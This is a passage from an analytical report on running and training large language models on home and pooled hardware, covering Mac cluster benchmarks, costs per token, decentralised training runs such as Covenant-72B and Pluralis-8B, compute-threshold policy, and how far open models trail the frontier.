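Setting up a cluster has become much easier. In December 2025, the owner had to restart each Mac in recovery mode and type a command to turn on RDMA. By June 2026, the owner could turn it on with a switch in the settings menu. A helper program now detects how the machines are connected, and one more command starts the model on all of them. Someone comfortable with a command line could do this in an afternoon, not counting the time to download the model.

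antirez suggests another approach that hardly depends on the cable. Each machine runs a different complete model, and the software combines their predictions or picks the continuation that one of them is more confident about. Earlier research on such ensembles found that they can do better than either model alone. He had not yet tried it himself, and two machines used this way still cannot run a model too big for one.

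### Outside tests on borrowed machines

Geerling, an engineer who reviews hardware, and Weinbach, an analyst at the research firm Creative Strategies, published their tests on the same day in December 2025. Apple lent each of them four M3 Ultra machines, two with 512 GB of memory and two with 256 GB. Each set had 1.5 TB in total and was priced at $39,596. Both testers used Exo, the open-source clustering program from EXO Labs. Their results are a useful check on Apple's own, but they cover only one configuration.

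On Kimi K2 Thinking, Geerling measured about 30 tokens per second and Weinbach about 25. The model takes up more than 600 GB and uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. At its average number of bytes per parameter, the four machines have a ceiling of about 170 tokens per second, and they reached 15 to 18 percent of it. The corresponding simple ceiling for Muse Spark Open on four M5 Ultras was 190 tokens per second. Apple reached 19 percent of that, which looks credible because it is close to the share reached in the outside tests.

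Weinbach's whole cluster peaked at less than 450 watts, or about 112 watts per machine. Apple's M3 Ultra peaked at about 200 watts when it ran a model alone. The tests differ in several ways, but the cluster's lower draw per machine is consistent with linked machines spending much of their time waiting.

Geerling also ran the models with llama.cpp, a popular program that spread each model's layers across the machines and did not support RDMA. On Qwen3 235B, llama.cpp became slower as he added machines, while Exo became faster. Whether a second computer helps can therefore depend on the software.

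The cluster was unreliable. Geerling was using prerelease software, and he was glad to have a script that could restart the whole cluster. When he ran a standard supercomputing test over Thunderbolt without RDMA, both Macs crashed within about a minute. He also found no way to install a macOS update from the command line, so he used screen sharing to click through such jobs on each machine. Apple and EXO Labs may have fixed many of these early problems since. But the published speeds were measured while the cluster was working, and nobody in these tests reports running one continuously for weeks.

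### Single machines and mixed pairs

One machine is enough for many purposes, particularly if the user accepts heavy quantization. antirez runs DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the largest Chinese open-weight models, at 2 bits on a single 512 GB M3 Ultra that cost about $12,000. His program DwarfStar reads prompts at 150 tokens per second and generates 10 to 13 tokens per second. He says the model "resists very well" at 2 bits and describes having it write a C compiler. This is an experienced programmer's impression, not a comparison with the full version, but it suggests that quantization can replace a second machine for some work. The main weakness is slow prefill, since a prompt of 65,536 tokens would take more than seven minutes to read.

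He gets better speeds from a laptop with an M5 Max and 128 GB of memory, which costs $6,000 to $7,000. It runs the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash at 2 bits, processing prompts at about 500 tokens per second and generating 35 to 40 tokens per second.

In November, Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio* compared a 256 GB M5 Ultra, priced at $12,300, with a Dell computer that is nearly identical to the DGX Spark. One test replayed recorded sessions of AI agents using Qwen 3.8, where most of the work is prefill. The M5 Ultra has more arithmetic speed than the Spark and four times the bandwidth, although prefill should suit the Spark's design. An earlier review by the same site had already put the M5 Ultra ahead of the Spark. Larger models, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, needed specially configured software to run properly. Buyers were waiting 13 to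 15 weeks for delivery.

The Spark worked better with the M3 Ultra, which was much slower at arithmetic. EXO Labs ran Llama 3.1 8B on a prompt of 8,192 tokens and generated 32 tokens of output.

| Set-up | Prefill | Decode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark | 1.47 s | 2.87 s | 4.34 s |
| M3 Ultra | 5.57 s | 0.85 s | 6.42 s |
| Both | 1.47 s | 0.85 s | 2.32 s |

Willison adds that the Mac had 256 GB of memory and that an ordinary 10-gigabit Ethernet cable connected the two. The Spark sent the cache for each layer while computing the next, so the transfer added no noticeable time. The pair was 2.8 times as fast as the Mac alone, but that speedup depends heavily on the answer being short. If the model had written 1,000 tokens instead of 32, decode on the Mac would have taken about 27 seconds with or without the Spark, and the advantage would have fallen to 15 percent.

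The prefill formula predicts 5.0 seconds for the M3 Ultra and 1.3 seconds for the Spark, within about 11 percent of these measurements. Calculations are thus quite reliable for prefill on one machine, less so for decode, and much too optimistic for decode on several linked machines.

| Tester | Machines | Model | Writing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 4 × M5 Ultra | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion, 4-bit | 36.7 tokens/s |
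| Geerling | 4 × M3 Ultra, lent by Apple | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion, 4-bit | about 30 tokens/s |
| Weinbach | 4 × M3 Ultra, lent by Apple | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion, 4-bit | about 25 tokens/s |
| antirez | 1 × M3 Ultra, 512 GB | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2-bit | 10–13 tokens/s |
| antirez | 1 × M5 Max laptop, 128 GB | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 2-bit | 35–40 tokens/s |

### Long prompts and several requests at once

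Most of these results are for short or moderate prompts, while coding agents often work with very long ones. *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B*, a results page from oMLX, a program for running models on Macs, includes a user's test across a wide range of prompt lengths. The test used a 128 GB M5 Max to run a model with 122 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active.

| Context | Reading speed | Writing speed | Peak memory |
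|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 914 tokens/s | 65 tokens/s | 66 GB |
| 8,000 tokens | 1,527 tokens/s | 59 tokens/s | 68 GB |
| 64,000 tokens | 835 tokens/s | 30 tokens/s | 76 GB |
| 195,000 tokens | 347 tokens/s | 14 tokens/s | 96 GB |

At the longest context, the user would wait more than nine minutes for the first token, and the model would then generate text at about a fifth of its original speed. Memory use grew by 30 GB. If most of that is the key-value cache, which the machine has to read again for every token, the extra reading takes 50 milliseconds per token at the M5 Max's bandwidth of about 600 GB per second and would account for nearly all of the slowdown.

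Handling several requests together raises total output. The same laptop produced 65 tokens per second with one request, 101 with two and 114 with four. Four agents could therefore work at the same time, each at a little under half the speed of a single agent. The gain levels off quickly, as expected for a mixture-of-experts model.

Gaming cards do much better at this if the model is small enough to fit. LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports 236 tokens per second for one user and up to 1,452 in total on an Nvidia RTX 5090, running a dense Meta model with 30 billion parameters at 4 bits. The card's bandwidth of about 1,800 GB per second should limit a single user to a little over 100 tokens per second. The higher speed comes from speculative decoding, in which a quick method predicts several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass, reading its parameters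 only once. The ceilings calculated earlier assume one token per pass, and speculative decoding can raise them on a Mac too. The gain is likely smaller for a mixture of experts, because the predicted tokens need different experts.

### Measured fine-tuning

Published measurements of fine-tuning on these machines are much rarer than those of inference. In her June talk, Likhomanenko used LoRA to tune the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 on M3 Ultras. One machine processed about 180 tokens of training text per second, and four processed about 600.

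The machines shared this work differently from inference. Each held a complete copy of the model and worked on different examples. After each step they averaged their corrections to keep the copies identical. If LoRA's added parameters amount to half a percent of the model, each machine has about 90 MB of corrections to send per step. That takes roughly a hundredth of a second at the 50 to 60 gigabits per second that Geerling gives as Thunderbolt's real speed. Full fine-tuning would produce 18 GB of corrections per machine, which would take several seconds to exchange.

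At the measured speeds, 10 million tokens would take about 15 hours on one M3 Ultra and about 4.5 hours on four. A smaller job, such as three passes over 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each, would take one machine a little more than two hours.

The result also supports the earlier estimates for larger models. LoRA needs about 4 operations per parameter per token, so 180 tokens per second comes to 6.5 trillion FLOP per second. That is a quarter of the M3 Ultra's peak, compared with the 30 percent assumed in the earlier calculation. If an M5 Ultra also reaches a quarter of its peak, tuning a 27-billion-parameter model with LoRA on 100 million tokens would take about three and a half days instead of three.

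Likhomanenko's demonstration is much weaker evidence about tuning a model the size of Muse Spark Open. Her method requires each machine to hold the whole model, and no Mac can hold Muse Spark Open, even at 4 bits. The software would have to split the model across machines and train it that way, with many more exchanges per step. That may well work, since Apple's software already splits such models for inference, but her talk demonstrated only the simpler method.

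Likhomanenko compared speeds and did not test whether tuning improved the model. Quality depends largely on the training examples, and the person tuning a model may need several attempts to get a good result. A home user can make a few attempts at 15 hours each.

### Cost per token

Running a large model at home is usually more expensive than paying someone else to run it. Fernandez found three hosting services that each charged $1.25 per million tokens read and $4.25 per million written for Muse Spark Open. Four 256 GB Mac Studios writing 36.73 tokens per second continuously would produce about 1.16 billion tokens a year. A hosting service would charge about $4,900 to write that many, so the Macs would need almost nine years to produce $43,196 worth of text.

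If the machines run constantly for three years, their purchase price works out to about $12.40 per million tokens generated. Electricity adds about $1.50, assuming 1,200 watts and 17 cents per kWh. The total is roughly $14, more than three times the hosted price. At two hours of use a day, which is more realistic for one person, the hardware alone costs about $150 per million tokens.

The comparison can change when the work involves much more reading than writing. If an agent reads ten new tokens for each one it writes, the hosted price rises to $16.75 per million tokens written. The Macs' cost rises only to about $15.50 if they read at half their calculated speed, so a cluster that is always busy would roughly break even. But agents often send the same text repeatedly, and the hosts charge only $0.15 per million cached tokens. With that discount, the hosted price is $5.75 and the Macs are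 again far more expensive.

Renting a whole server makes sense only for heavier use. Hugging Face tested the 4-bit model on eight Nvidia B200 chips, and Weinbach estimates that a B200 server has at least 50 times the throughput of his Mac cluster. If each chip rents for $5 an hour, the price of four Mac Studios would cover all eight for about 1,080 hours, or three hours a day for a year. One person could not use most of that capacity. A hosting service can charge so little per token because it shares the capacity among many customers.

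Weinbach concluded that buying a cluster just to run Kimi K2 for himself made no sense, but he thought the case was stronger for offices that already own the machines. A film studio, for example, might have four Mac Studios on four desks and link them to run a large model. The extra cost would be mainly electricity, at about $1.50 per million tokens for the M5 Ultras. That is less than the hosted price, even before counting the hosts' charges for reading prompts.

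## Demonstrations of pooled devices over the internet

A message between two homes takes tens of milliseconds to arrive, about a thousand times as long as one between two Macs joined by a Thunderbolt cable. Volunteers have still run and even trained language models over such connections. Running a large model this way is slow for any single user. Training has gone further than Sastry and colleagues expected in 2024, but each participant in the largest run supplied at least one server full of data-centre chips, so that run is weak evidence of what home devices can do. The best test on consumer graphics cards produced a model about an eighth the size of the one from that run.

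### Who owns the computers and who coordinates them

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several clusters that are far apart, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, members of a community contribute the computers and no central body coordinates them. The paper's example is INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the startup Prime Intellect trained with contributors on different continents. According to the paper, no project is fully decentralised yet, because some organisation still assigns or checks the work.

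This distinction is about control, not the hardware people contribute. One participant in a decentralised run may contribute a gaming PC and another a rack of data-centre chips, but only the gaming PC is relevant to home computing.

It also matters whether a pool runs models or trains them. Running an open-weight model gives more people access to something its developer has already published, while training could produce a model that no monitored company made.

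### Why distance slows a model down

Tensor parallelism is impractical over the internet, since by the earlier estimate it would take more than two seconds per token. Internet pools therefore use pipeline parallelism. Since each token must pass through every machine before the next one can start, the speed for one user is at most

tokens per second ≤ 1 ÷ (number of stages × time per stage), or R ≤ 1 ÷ (n × d).

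Suppose eight homes each hold an eighth of a model, and each home takes 50 milliseconds to run its part and send the result to the next. One token then takes 8 × 50 = 400 milliseconds, so the user gets at most 2.5 tokens per second.

Faster broadband hardly reduces the delay in sending each token's data between homes. In a model with 8,192 numbers in each intermediate result, a typical width for 70 billion parameters, one home sends the next about 16 KB per token. That takes 2 milliseconds at a home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, and most of the remaining delay comes from distance and the equipment along the route. Upload speed matters much more for long prompts. A prompt of 8,192 tokens produces 134 MB of intermediate results at each step of the chain, and each home would need 18 seconds to upload them at the same speed.

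But many users can share the same pipeline. If computing takes 10 of the 50 milliseconds and travel takes the rest, each machine works on one user's token for 10 milliseconds and then waits 390 for the next. In that time it could serve 39 other users. Forty users would each get 2.5 tokens per second, for a total of 100. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) describes BloomBee, a system for work that nobody is waiting for, which is explicitly designed for high total output rather than fast responses.

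Larger models need more machines and so run more slowly. The 4-bit version of Muse Spark Open would fill sixteen gaming cards with 32 GB each. At 50 milliseconds per stage, one user would get 1.25 tokens per second, compared with an estimated 18 or more from two Mac Studios running locally. Speculative decoding could narrow the gap, because each pass through the cards could then confirm several tokens. Even so, anyone who can afford two high-memory desktops has little reason to use a pool of sixteen strangers' cards instead.

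### From Petals to networks of idle Macs

Petals, released in 2022, was the first well-known system of this kind. Volunteers each hosted part of BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) reports that they ran it at roughly one step per second. At one token per step, a 300-word answer would have taken more than five minutes.

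Petals had no overall plan for which machine should hold which layers, so the slowest participants often limited its speed. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes software meant to fix this, which measures the delays between machines, keeps each pipeline within one region and uses as few stages as possible. In a test running the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 on five Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming cards and two RTX 4090s, the software completed up to 0.40 requests per second at 16 bits, against 0.11 for HexGen, a competing system.

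The abstract describes the machines as "real volunteer nodes", but the researchers set them up in several data centres, with an average delay of 10 milliseconds between them. Home connections would probably be slower. The paper also gives an average latency of 37.6 milliseconds in one test, which cannot be the time for a complete reply. An RTX 5090 needs about 36 milliseconds just to read the model's 64 GB, which it must do for every token. The figure makes more sense in seconds, which would mean the average user waited more than half a minute.

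The more recent BloomBee achieved up to 1.76 times the throughput of Petals and another system, Helix, but software cannot remove the delay between distant machines.

*Prima.cpp* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used four actual household devices connected by Wi-Fi in one place. The program sends each token around the ring of devices several times. While one device computes, the others load their next few layers from disk, so the group does not need enough memory for the whole model. A 70-billion-parameter model took 674 milliseconds per token, or about 1.5 tokens per second. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 26 tokens per second with speculative decoding. These are good results for ordinary hardware, but the design would be slower over the internet. Three rounds of four devices require twelve crossings per token, which would add 600 milliseconds if each took 50 milliseconds.

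A newer kind of network avoids most of the problem by not splitting the model. Eigen Labs, a company known for blockchain software, launched Darkbloom on 15 April, according to AI Beat's *darkbloom distributed inference* (2026). The network routes requests to idle Macs and pays their owners, as Darkbloom's *Decentralized Private AI Inference* explains. Each request appears to go to a single machine. If so, the user gets roughly the speed of that Mac, which was 35 to 40 tokens per second in antirez's tests of a recent laptop with a suitable model, and the network can offer only models that fit on one participant's computer.

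AI Beat reported that Darkbloom's launch prices were about 70 percent below those of large cloud providers. Darkbloom's *Cost-efficient private AI inference* now advertises prices about 50 percent below those of typical competitors. Darkbloom encrypts the prompts, but it puts a company back between the user and the hardware. That company has to take customers' payments and pass them on, which leaves more of a record than a Mac used only by its owner.

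### Training with little communication

On home connections, the usual method of averaging corrections after every step would be far too slow for a large model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. At 60 megabits per second, each exchange of corrections would take about eight days, and training required about 235,000 exchanges, so they would take about 5,000 years in total.

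DiLoCo, a method that Google researchers published in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer. Everyone starts a round with the same parameters, θ. Participant m trains alone for H steps on separate data, ends with the parameters θₘ, and sends the difference between the two. The M participants' differences are averaged:

average change Δ = (1/M) × the sum of (θ − θₘ).

All copies then move to θ − αΔ, where α is a step size, and the next round begins. With α = 1, the new model is the average of the participants' models. The original version also carries over some of the change from previous rounds, which improves the result.

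DiLoCo trained models with up to 500 steps between exchanges and little loss of quality. The loss of quality grows with the number of participants, though, because their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI cites later research in which going from one participant to eight had the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to reach the same quality.

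Participants can also compress what they send by storing each change in fewer bits, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for a later round. These savings multiply with those from exchanging updates less often.

Large companies want the same methods for their own data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a version in which no group of chips waits for the others. A central program merges updates from whichever groups have sent them, and a group that fails can catch up later. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, the system spent 40 percent of its time on useful work when all the chips were in one group and 86 percent when they were split into sixteen. A single owner controls every chip in this system, but volunteers would also benefit from its tolerance of failures, since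 home computers drop out of a run far more often than data-centre chips fail.

### What each participant supplied to Covenant-72B

The largest decentralised training run reported by March 2026 produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how participants trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the formula used earlier, that took

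6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8×10²³ FLOP.

Anyone could join without approval. A validator program checked whether each participant's update improved the model's predictions, and the project paid contributors through a blockchain. At most 20 participants contributed to a round, with an average of 16.9, and at least 70 took part over the whole run.

The project expected each participant to bring at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre chips. At the rental price of $5 an hour per chip assumed in earlier cost estimates, eight would cost $960 a day. A full round used at least 160 B200s.

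The compression method, SparseLoCo, divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes from each block. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position. That averages 0.22 bits per parameter instead of 32, a 146-fold reduction. Participants exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, computing for 20 minutes and then communicating for about 70 seconds, so their chips were busy 94.5 percent of the time.

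The paper's connection speeds do not quite fit this. Each compressed update is about 2 GB, and in a full round each participant had to download 19 others, or 38 GB. That would take ten minutes at the stated limit of 500 megabits per second per participant. The numbers roughly agree if the limit applied to each of a participant's eight chips, for a total of 4 gigabits per second, which is well beyond most home connections.

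Memory and computing speed would have been bigger problems for a home user than the download. Every participant needed a complete copy of the model and the extra data for training it, which takes 1.16 TB at the usual 16 bytes per parameter. Three 512 GB Mac Studios have enough memory for this. But eight H100s do as much arithmetic as 57 M5 Ultras, and a B200 is faster than an H100, so the three Macs would need more than six hours for the work that other participants finished in 20 minutes.

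Covenant-72B is a competent model by the standards of 2023. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, it scored 67.1 percent. Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6 percent. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The Covenant-72B project therefore showed that independent owners of data-centre chips can train a usable large model over the internet, but it did not test whether owners of home computers can.

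### Training on gaming and workstation cards

Pluralis Research, another startup, tested something closer to that. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* on a 40-day public run in May and June that trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens. The run used 3.08×10²² FLOP, about a sixteenth of Covenant-72B's total.

Pluralis split the model into seven stages and gave each computer only one, so participants did not need to hold the whole model. This normally involves a lot of traffic, because the stages exchange intermediate results for every piece of text. One exchange would be 671 megabits, which would take more than three seconds on the slowest connection Pluralis allowed. Pluralis designed the model so that these results could be compressed a hundredfold without further loss. Computers working on the same stage also averaged only 5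 percent of their parameters every 20 steps, in the background.

Outsiders contributed 330 machines over the run, with about 60 active at any time. Of the 330, 55 percent had RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming cards, 22 percent had L40S data-centre cards, and the rest had expensive workstation cards. To join, a machine needed at least 24 GB of graphics memory, 80 GB of ordinary memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second.

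Many of these machines were probably not in homes. The median contributor had 504 GB of ordinary memory and a 703-megabit connection, which looks more like a rented server with a gaming card than a gaming PC. By late June the L40S had become the most common card among active contributors.

Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power. Its data-centre machines ran all of the first and last stages, which accounted for 30 percent of the pool's arithmetic speed, and it kept four more machines on each of the five stages in between. If those machines used the same type of card, the company provided a little over half of the total.

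The run was efficient given these conditions, processing about 170,000 tokens per second, or 63 percent of the throughput of data-centre H100s with the same nominal speed. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping it. The model's prediction error stayed slightly above that of a comparison run on a dedicated cluster. Both runs used the same compression, so the gap reflects the effect of unreliable participants and connections, not the full effect of training over the internet.

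| Model | Parameters | Training compute | Typical participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6×10²² FLOP | Server with 8 H100s |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | 4.8×10²³ FLOP | At least 8 B200s |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 3.1×10²² FLOP | One gaming, workstation or L40S card, plus Pluralis's own machines |

The whole Pluralis pool had a nominal speed of about 40 H100s. At the pace of the Pluralis run, 10²⁵ FLOP would take more than 35 years. Finishing in 100 days would require a pool about 130 times as large, or roughly 14,000 machines, even if efficiency did not fall. Efficiency probably would fall, though. The last stage was the bottleneck, and Pluralis chose not to add machines to it because more copies would have drifted further apart and slowed the model's learning.

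Finding enough volunteers would also be a problem. Pluralis capped the number of contributors and so turned many away, but only 612 distinct internet addresses tried to join during the entire run.

### How far internet training could grow

According to Epoch AI, the largest decentralised training runs had used about a thousandth of the compute behind frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4 by December 2025. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

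Epoch AI does not expect limited bandwidth to stop this growth, since developers have yet to combine many of the known compression methods. It doubts whether anyone can gather enough computers, and looks at two earlier networks for comparison. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins on their own computers, peaked at 2.43×10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Over 100 days, that rate would give about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, the estimated training compute of GPT-4. Bitcoin miners own equipment worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3×10²⁷ FLOP. From these cases it concludes that networks for training AI over the internet could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger and, with longer runs, use 50 to 5,000 times as much compute. It still thinks they are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

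The Folding@home comparison overstates what home computers could contribute to AI training. Kryś and colleagues warn against translating its speed directly into AI training, which is a very different kind of work. One computer can run a protein simulation for a long time without exchanging data with the others, but computers doing even low-communication training cannot work independently to the same extent. Bitcoin is better evidence of the effect of financial incentives than of spare capacity at home, because its miners buy specialised machines to earn a profit.

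Two of Epoch AI's other figures also look too favourable. At 20-fold growth a year, a 50- to 5,000-fold increase would take one to three years, but Epoch AI says it would take three to six years to reach the point where growth has to slow. Epoch AI also estimates that Templar, the network behind Covenant-72B, achieved 9×10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times less than the largest data centres. Lidin and colleagues' batch sizes and round times imply only about 7×10¹⁶ FLOP per second, which would make the gap more than 4,000-fold.

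Growth may already have slowed. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, whose technical report appeared 15 months earlier. That is about fivefold growth a year, no faster than for frontier training runs. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they give little reason to think that volunteers are closing the gap quickly.

The startups have also missed some of their own targets. In 2025 Kryś and colleagues estimated that companies in this field had raised about $145 million, aiming to train models as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of that year. Prime Intellect, which had set that goal, then trained its next large model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised cluster.

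### Two views of what this means for policy

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that governments can still keep track of frontier training. Lennart Heim, a co-author of Sastry and colleagues' report, and Konstantin Pilz told the publication that fears to the contrary are overstated. Transformer also cites research suggesting that only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre compute to train frontier models, even if they spread the work across several sites. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, called frontier training on a network of ordinary computers almost impossible.

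The results so far support this. The most ambitious open run was about a thousand times smaller than Grok 4's, and the best test on consumer cards was 16 times smaller still. Kryś and colleagues also point out that low-communication methods do not reduce the compute a model needs, and that large companies can adopt any improvement the volunteers find. The argument is less reassuring below the frontier. At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B, so ownership of useful training hardware is much less concentrated than ownership of frontier clusters.

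Transformer's "yet" refers to reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful approaches more likely. Producing the attempts is ordinary inference, which participants can do separately and with a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way for INTELLECT-2, which it built from an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The machines producing attempts used four times as much compute as those doing the training.

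This work would suit high-memory desktops better than any other part of training, because it depends mainly on decode. The desktops would still have to download the updated model regularly. At 16 bits, a 32-billion-parameter model is 64 GB, which takes about 43 minutes to download on a 200-megabit connection. The benefit is also uncertain, since Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. They could not tell whether the decentralised method was responsible.

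The policy writer Dean Ball reached a more pessimistic conclusion in autumn 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. He criticised rules that apply only above a set amount of training compute, such as 10²⁶ FLOP. He argued that if developers could divide a run among many facilities, customer checks done separately at each facility might never detect it. Ball was mostly thinking of data centres. He mentioned a Folding@home for AI as the most extreme possibility and called it unlikely.

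Ball listed several unknowns, including whether a run could span facilities with different owners or combine different types of hardware. Covenant-72B has since shown that the owners can differ, and Pluralis-8B has shown that a run can mix several models of Nvidia card. Both results support his argument. But Covenant-72B used about 200 times less compute than the 10²⁶ threshold, and Pluralis-8B more than 3,000 times less. Neither run would have triggered the rule even in a single building, so neither is an example of decentralisation defeating a threshold.

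Ball's other argument is more relevant to homes and does not depend on the internet. Developers keep finding ways to use less compute, so models that would once have exceeded a fixed threshold can now be trained below it. For example, 18 months after GPT-4 appeared, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on important tests. Home users can download such models, or much larger ones such as Muse Spark Open, instead of training their own from scratch. By the earlier estimate, fine-tuning Muse Spark Open on 100 million tokens would take about 2.5×10¹⁹ FLOP, one four-millionth of the threshold.

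## Field evidence on capability, misuse and numbers of machines

In 2025, the best models that fit on one gaming card trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months on benchmarks. By spring 2026, the best open-weight models of any size trailed by about four months. Home machines can therefore run capable models. There is much less evidence that people use them to cause harm. Apple's published sales figures do not separate high-memory machines from other Macs.

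### How far home models trail the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best closed models with models small enough for an Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card that then cost under $2,500. It used four measures: GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions; MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test; an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis; and LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. One of the small models, the Korean EXAONE 4.0 32B, scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent.

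Epoch AI warned that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so their lag in real use may be longer than benchmarks suggest. Its own data support this. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, with only 4 billion parameters, scored 61 percent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 60 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. On MMLU-Pro, however, Hunyuan scored 52 percent and Sonnet 77. Tuning may explain the difference, or it may be that a small model can learn to reason but has less room to store facts. Either way, a single benchmark can make a tiny model look as good as a much more useful one.

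The second measure covers open-weight models of any size. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since January 2026, the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and four months is slightly more than the three-month gap Epoch AI found in October 2025. The open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

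The same index gives a rough update of the gaming-card figure. Epoch AI lists a Qwen 3.5 model from February 2026 with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. At 4 bits it takes up about 20 GB, so it fits on an RTX 5090. Its score of 144.9 is between those of OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, and o3, from April 2025, which puts it 10 to 13 months behind. This is a single model with a wide margin of error, but it suggests that small models have not closed the gap since 2025.

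### Which models fit on which machines

Epoch AI's list includes several open-weight models whose names include their sizes, so the memory formula can be used to calculate where they fit. The table's sizes for the 4-bit versions are the actual size for Muse Spark Open, a figure based on an earlier Kimi model for Kimi K2.6, and calculations using an assumed average of 4.5 bits per parameter for the rest.

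| Model | Index score | Size at 4 bits | Smallest suitable machine at 4 bits | Highest precision on one 512 GB Mac |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 35 billion | 144.9 | 20 GB | Gaming card with 32 GB | 16-bit |
| gpt-oss-120b | 140.8 | 68 GB | DGX Spark, 128 GB | 16-bit |
| Qwen3, 235 billion (July 2025) | 145.8 | 132 GB | Framework Desktop, 192 GB | 16-bit, with little room left |
| Qwen 3.5, 397 billion | 146.1 | 223 GB | Mac Studio, 256 GB | 8-bit |
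| Muse Spark Open, 816 billion | — | 493 GB | Two Mac Studios, 512 GB each | About 3.5-bit |
| Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | Over 600 GB if it is the size of Kimi K2 Thinking | Two Mac Studios, 512 GB each | About 3-bit |

The two Qwen 3.5 scores come from versions that Alibaba hosts, and the downloadable models may perform slightly differently.

The 397-billion-parameter Qwen needs eleven times as much memory as the 35-billion one but scores only 1.2 points higher, well within the margin of error. On this index, the models that fit on one $10,799 Mac Studio score little higher than those that fit on a gaming card. A larger gain requires two Mac Studios running a model like Kimi K2.6. Benchmark tuning may hide some of the difference, since large models should know more and cope better with unfamiliar work. But the scores are a reason to doubt that high-memory machines are far more worrying than ordinary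 gaming PCs.

### Hacking ability

General benchmarks are a poor guide to danger, so tests of hacking skill are more useful here. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares open and closed models on 70 short tasks. Each model had five attempts at each task. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier.

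AISI also ran a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so open models had been catching up. The simulated networks had no defenders, so the results are weaker evidence about attacks on a well-protected company.

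The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly behind the strongest closed US models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind on an index of hacking ability, a gap no narrower than AISI's range. AISI had warned that its result might not hold after April, when the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances.

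At least one of the models AISI tested can run on a desktop computer. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older, on the short tasks, and antirez ran it on a single 512 GB Mac Studio. However, he had to quantize it to 2 bits, and these tests did not measure how well it hacks at that precision. His machine was also slow. It would need between five hours and almost three days to process the 2.5 million tokens AISI allowed per attempt, depending on how many were input and how many were output.

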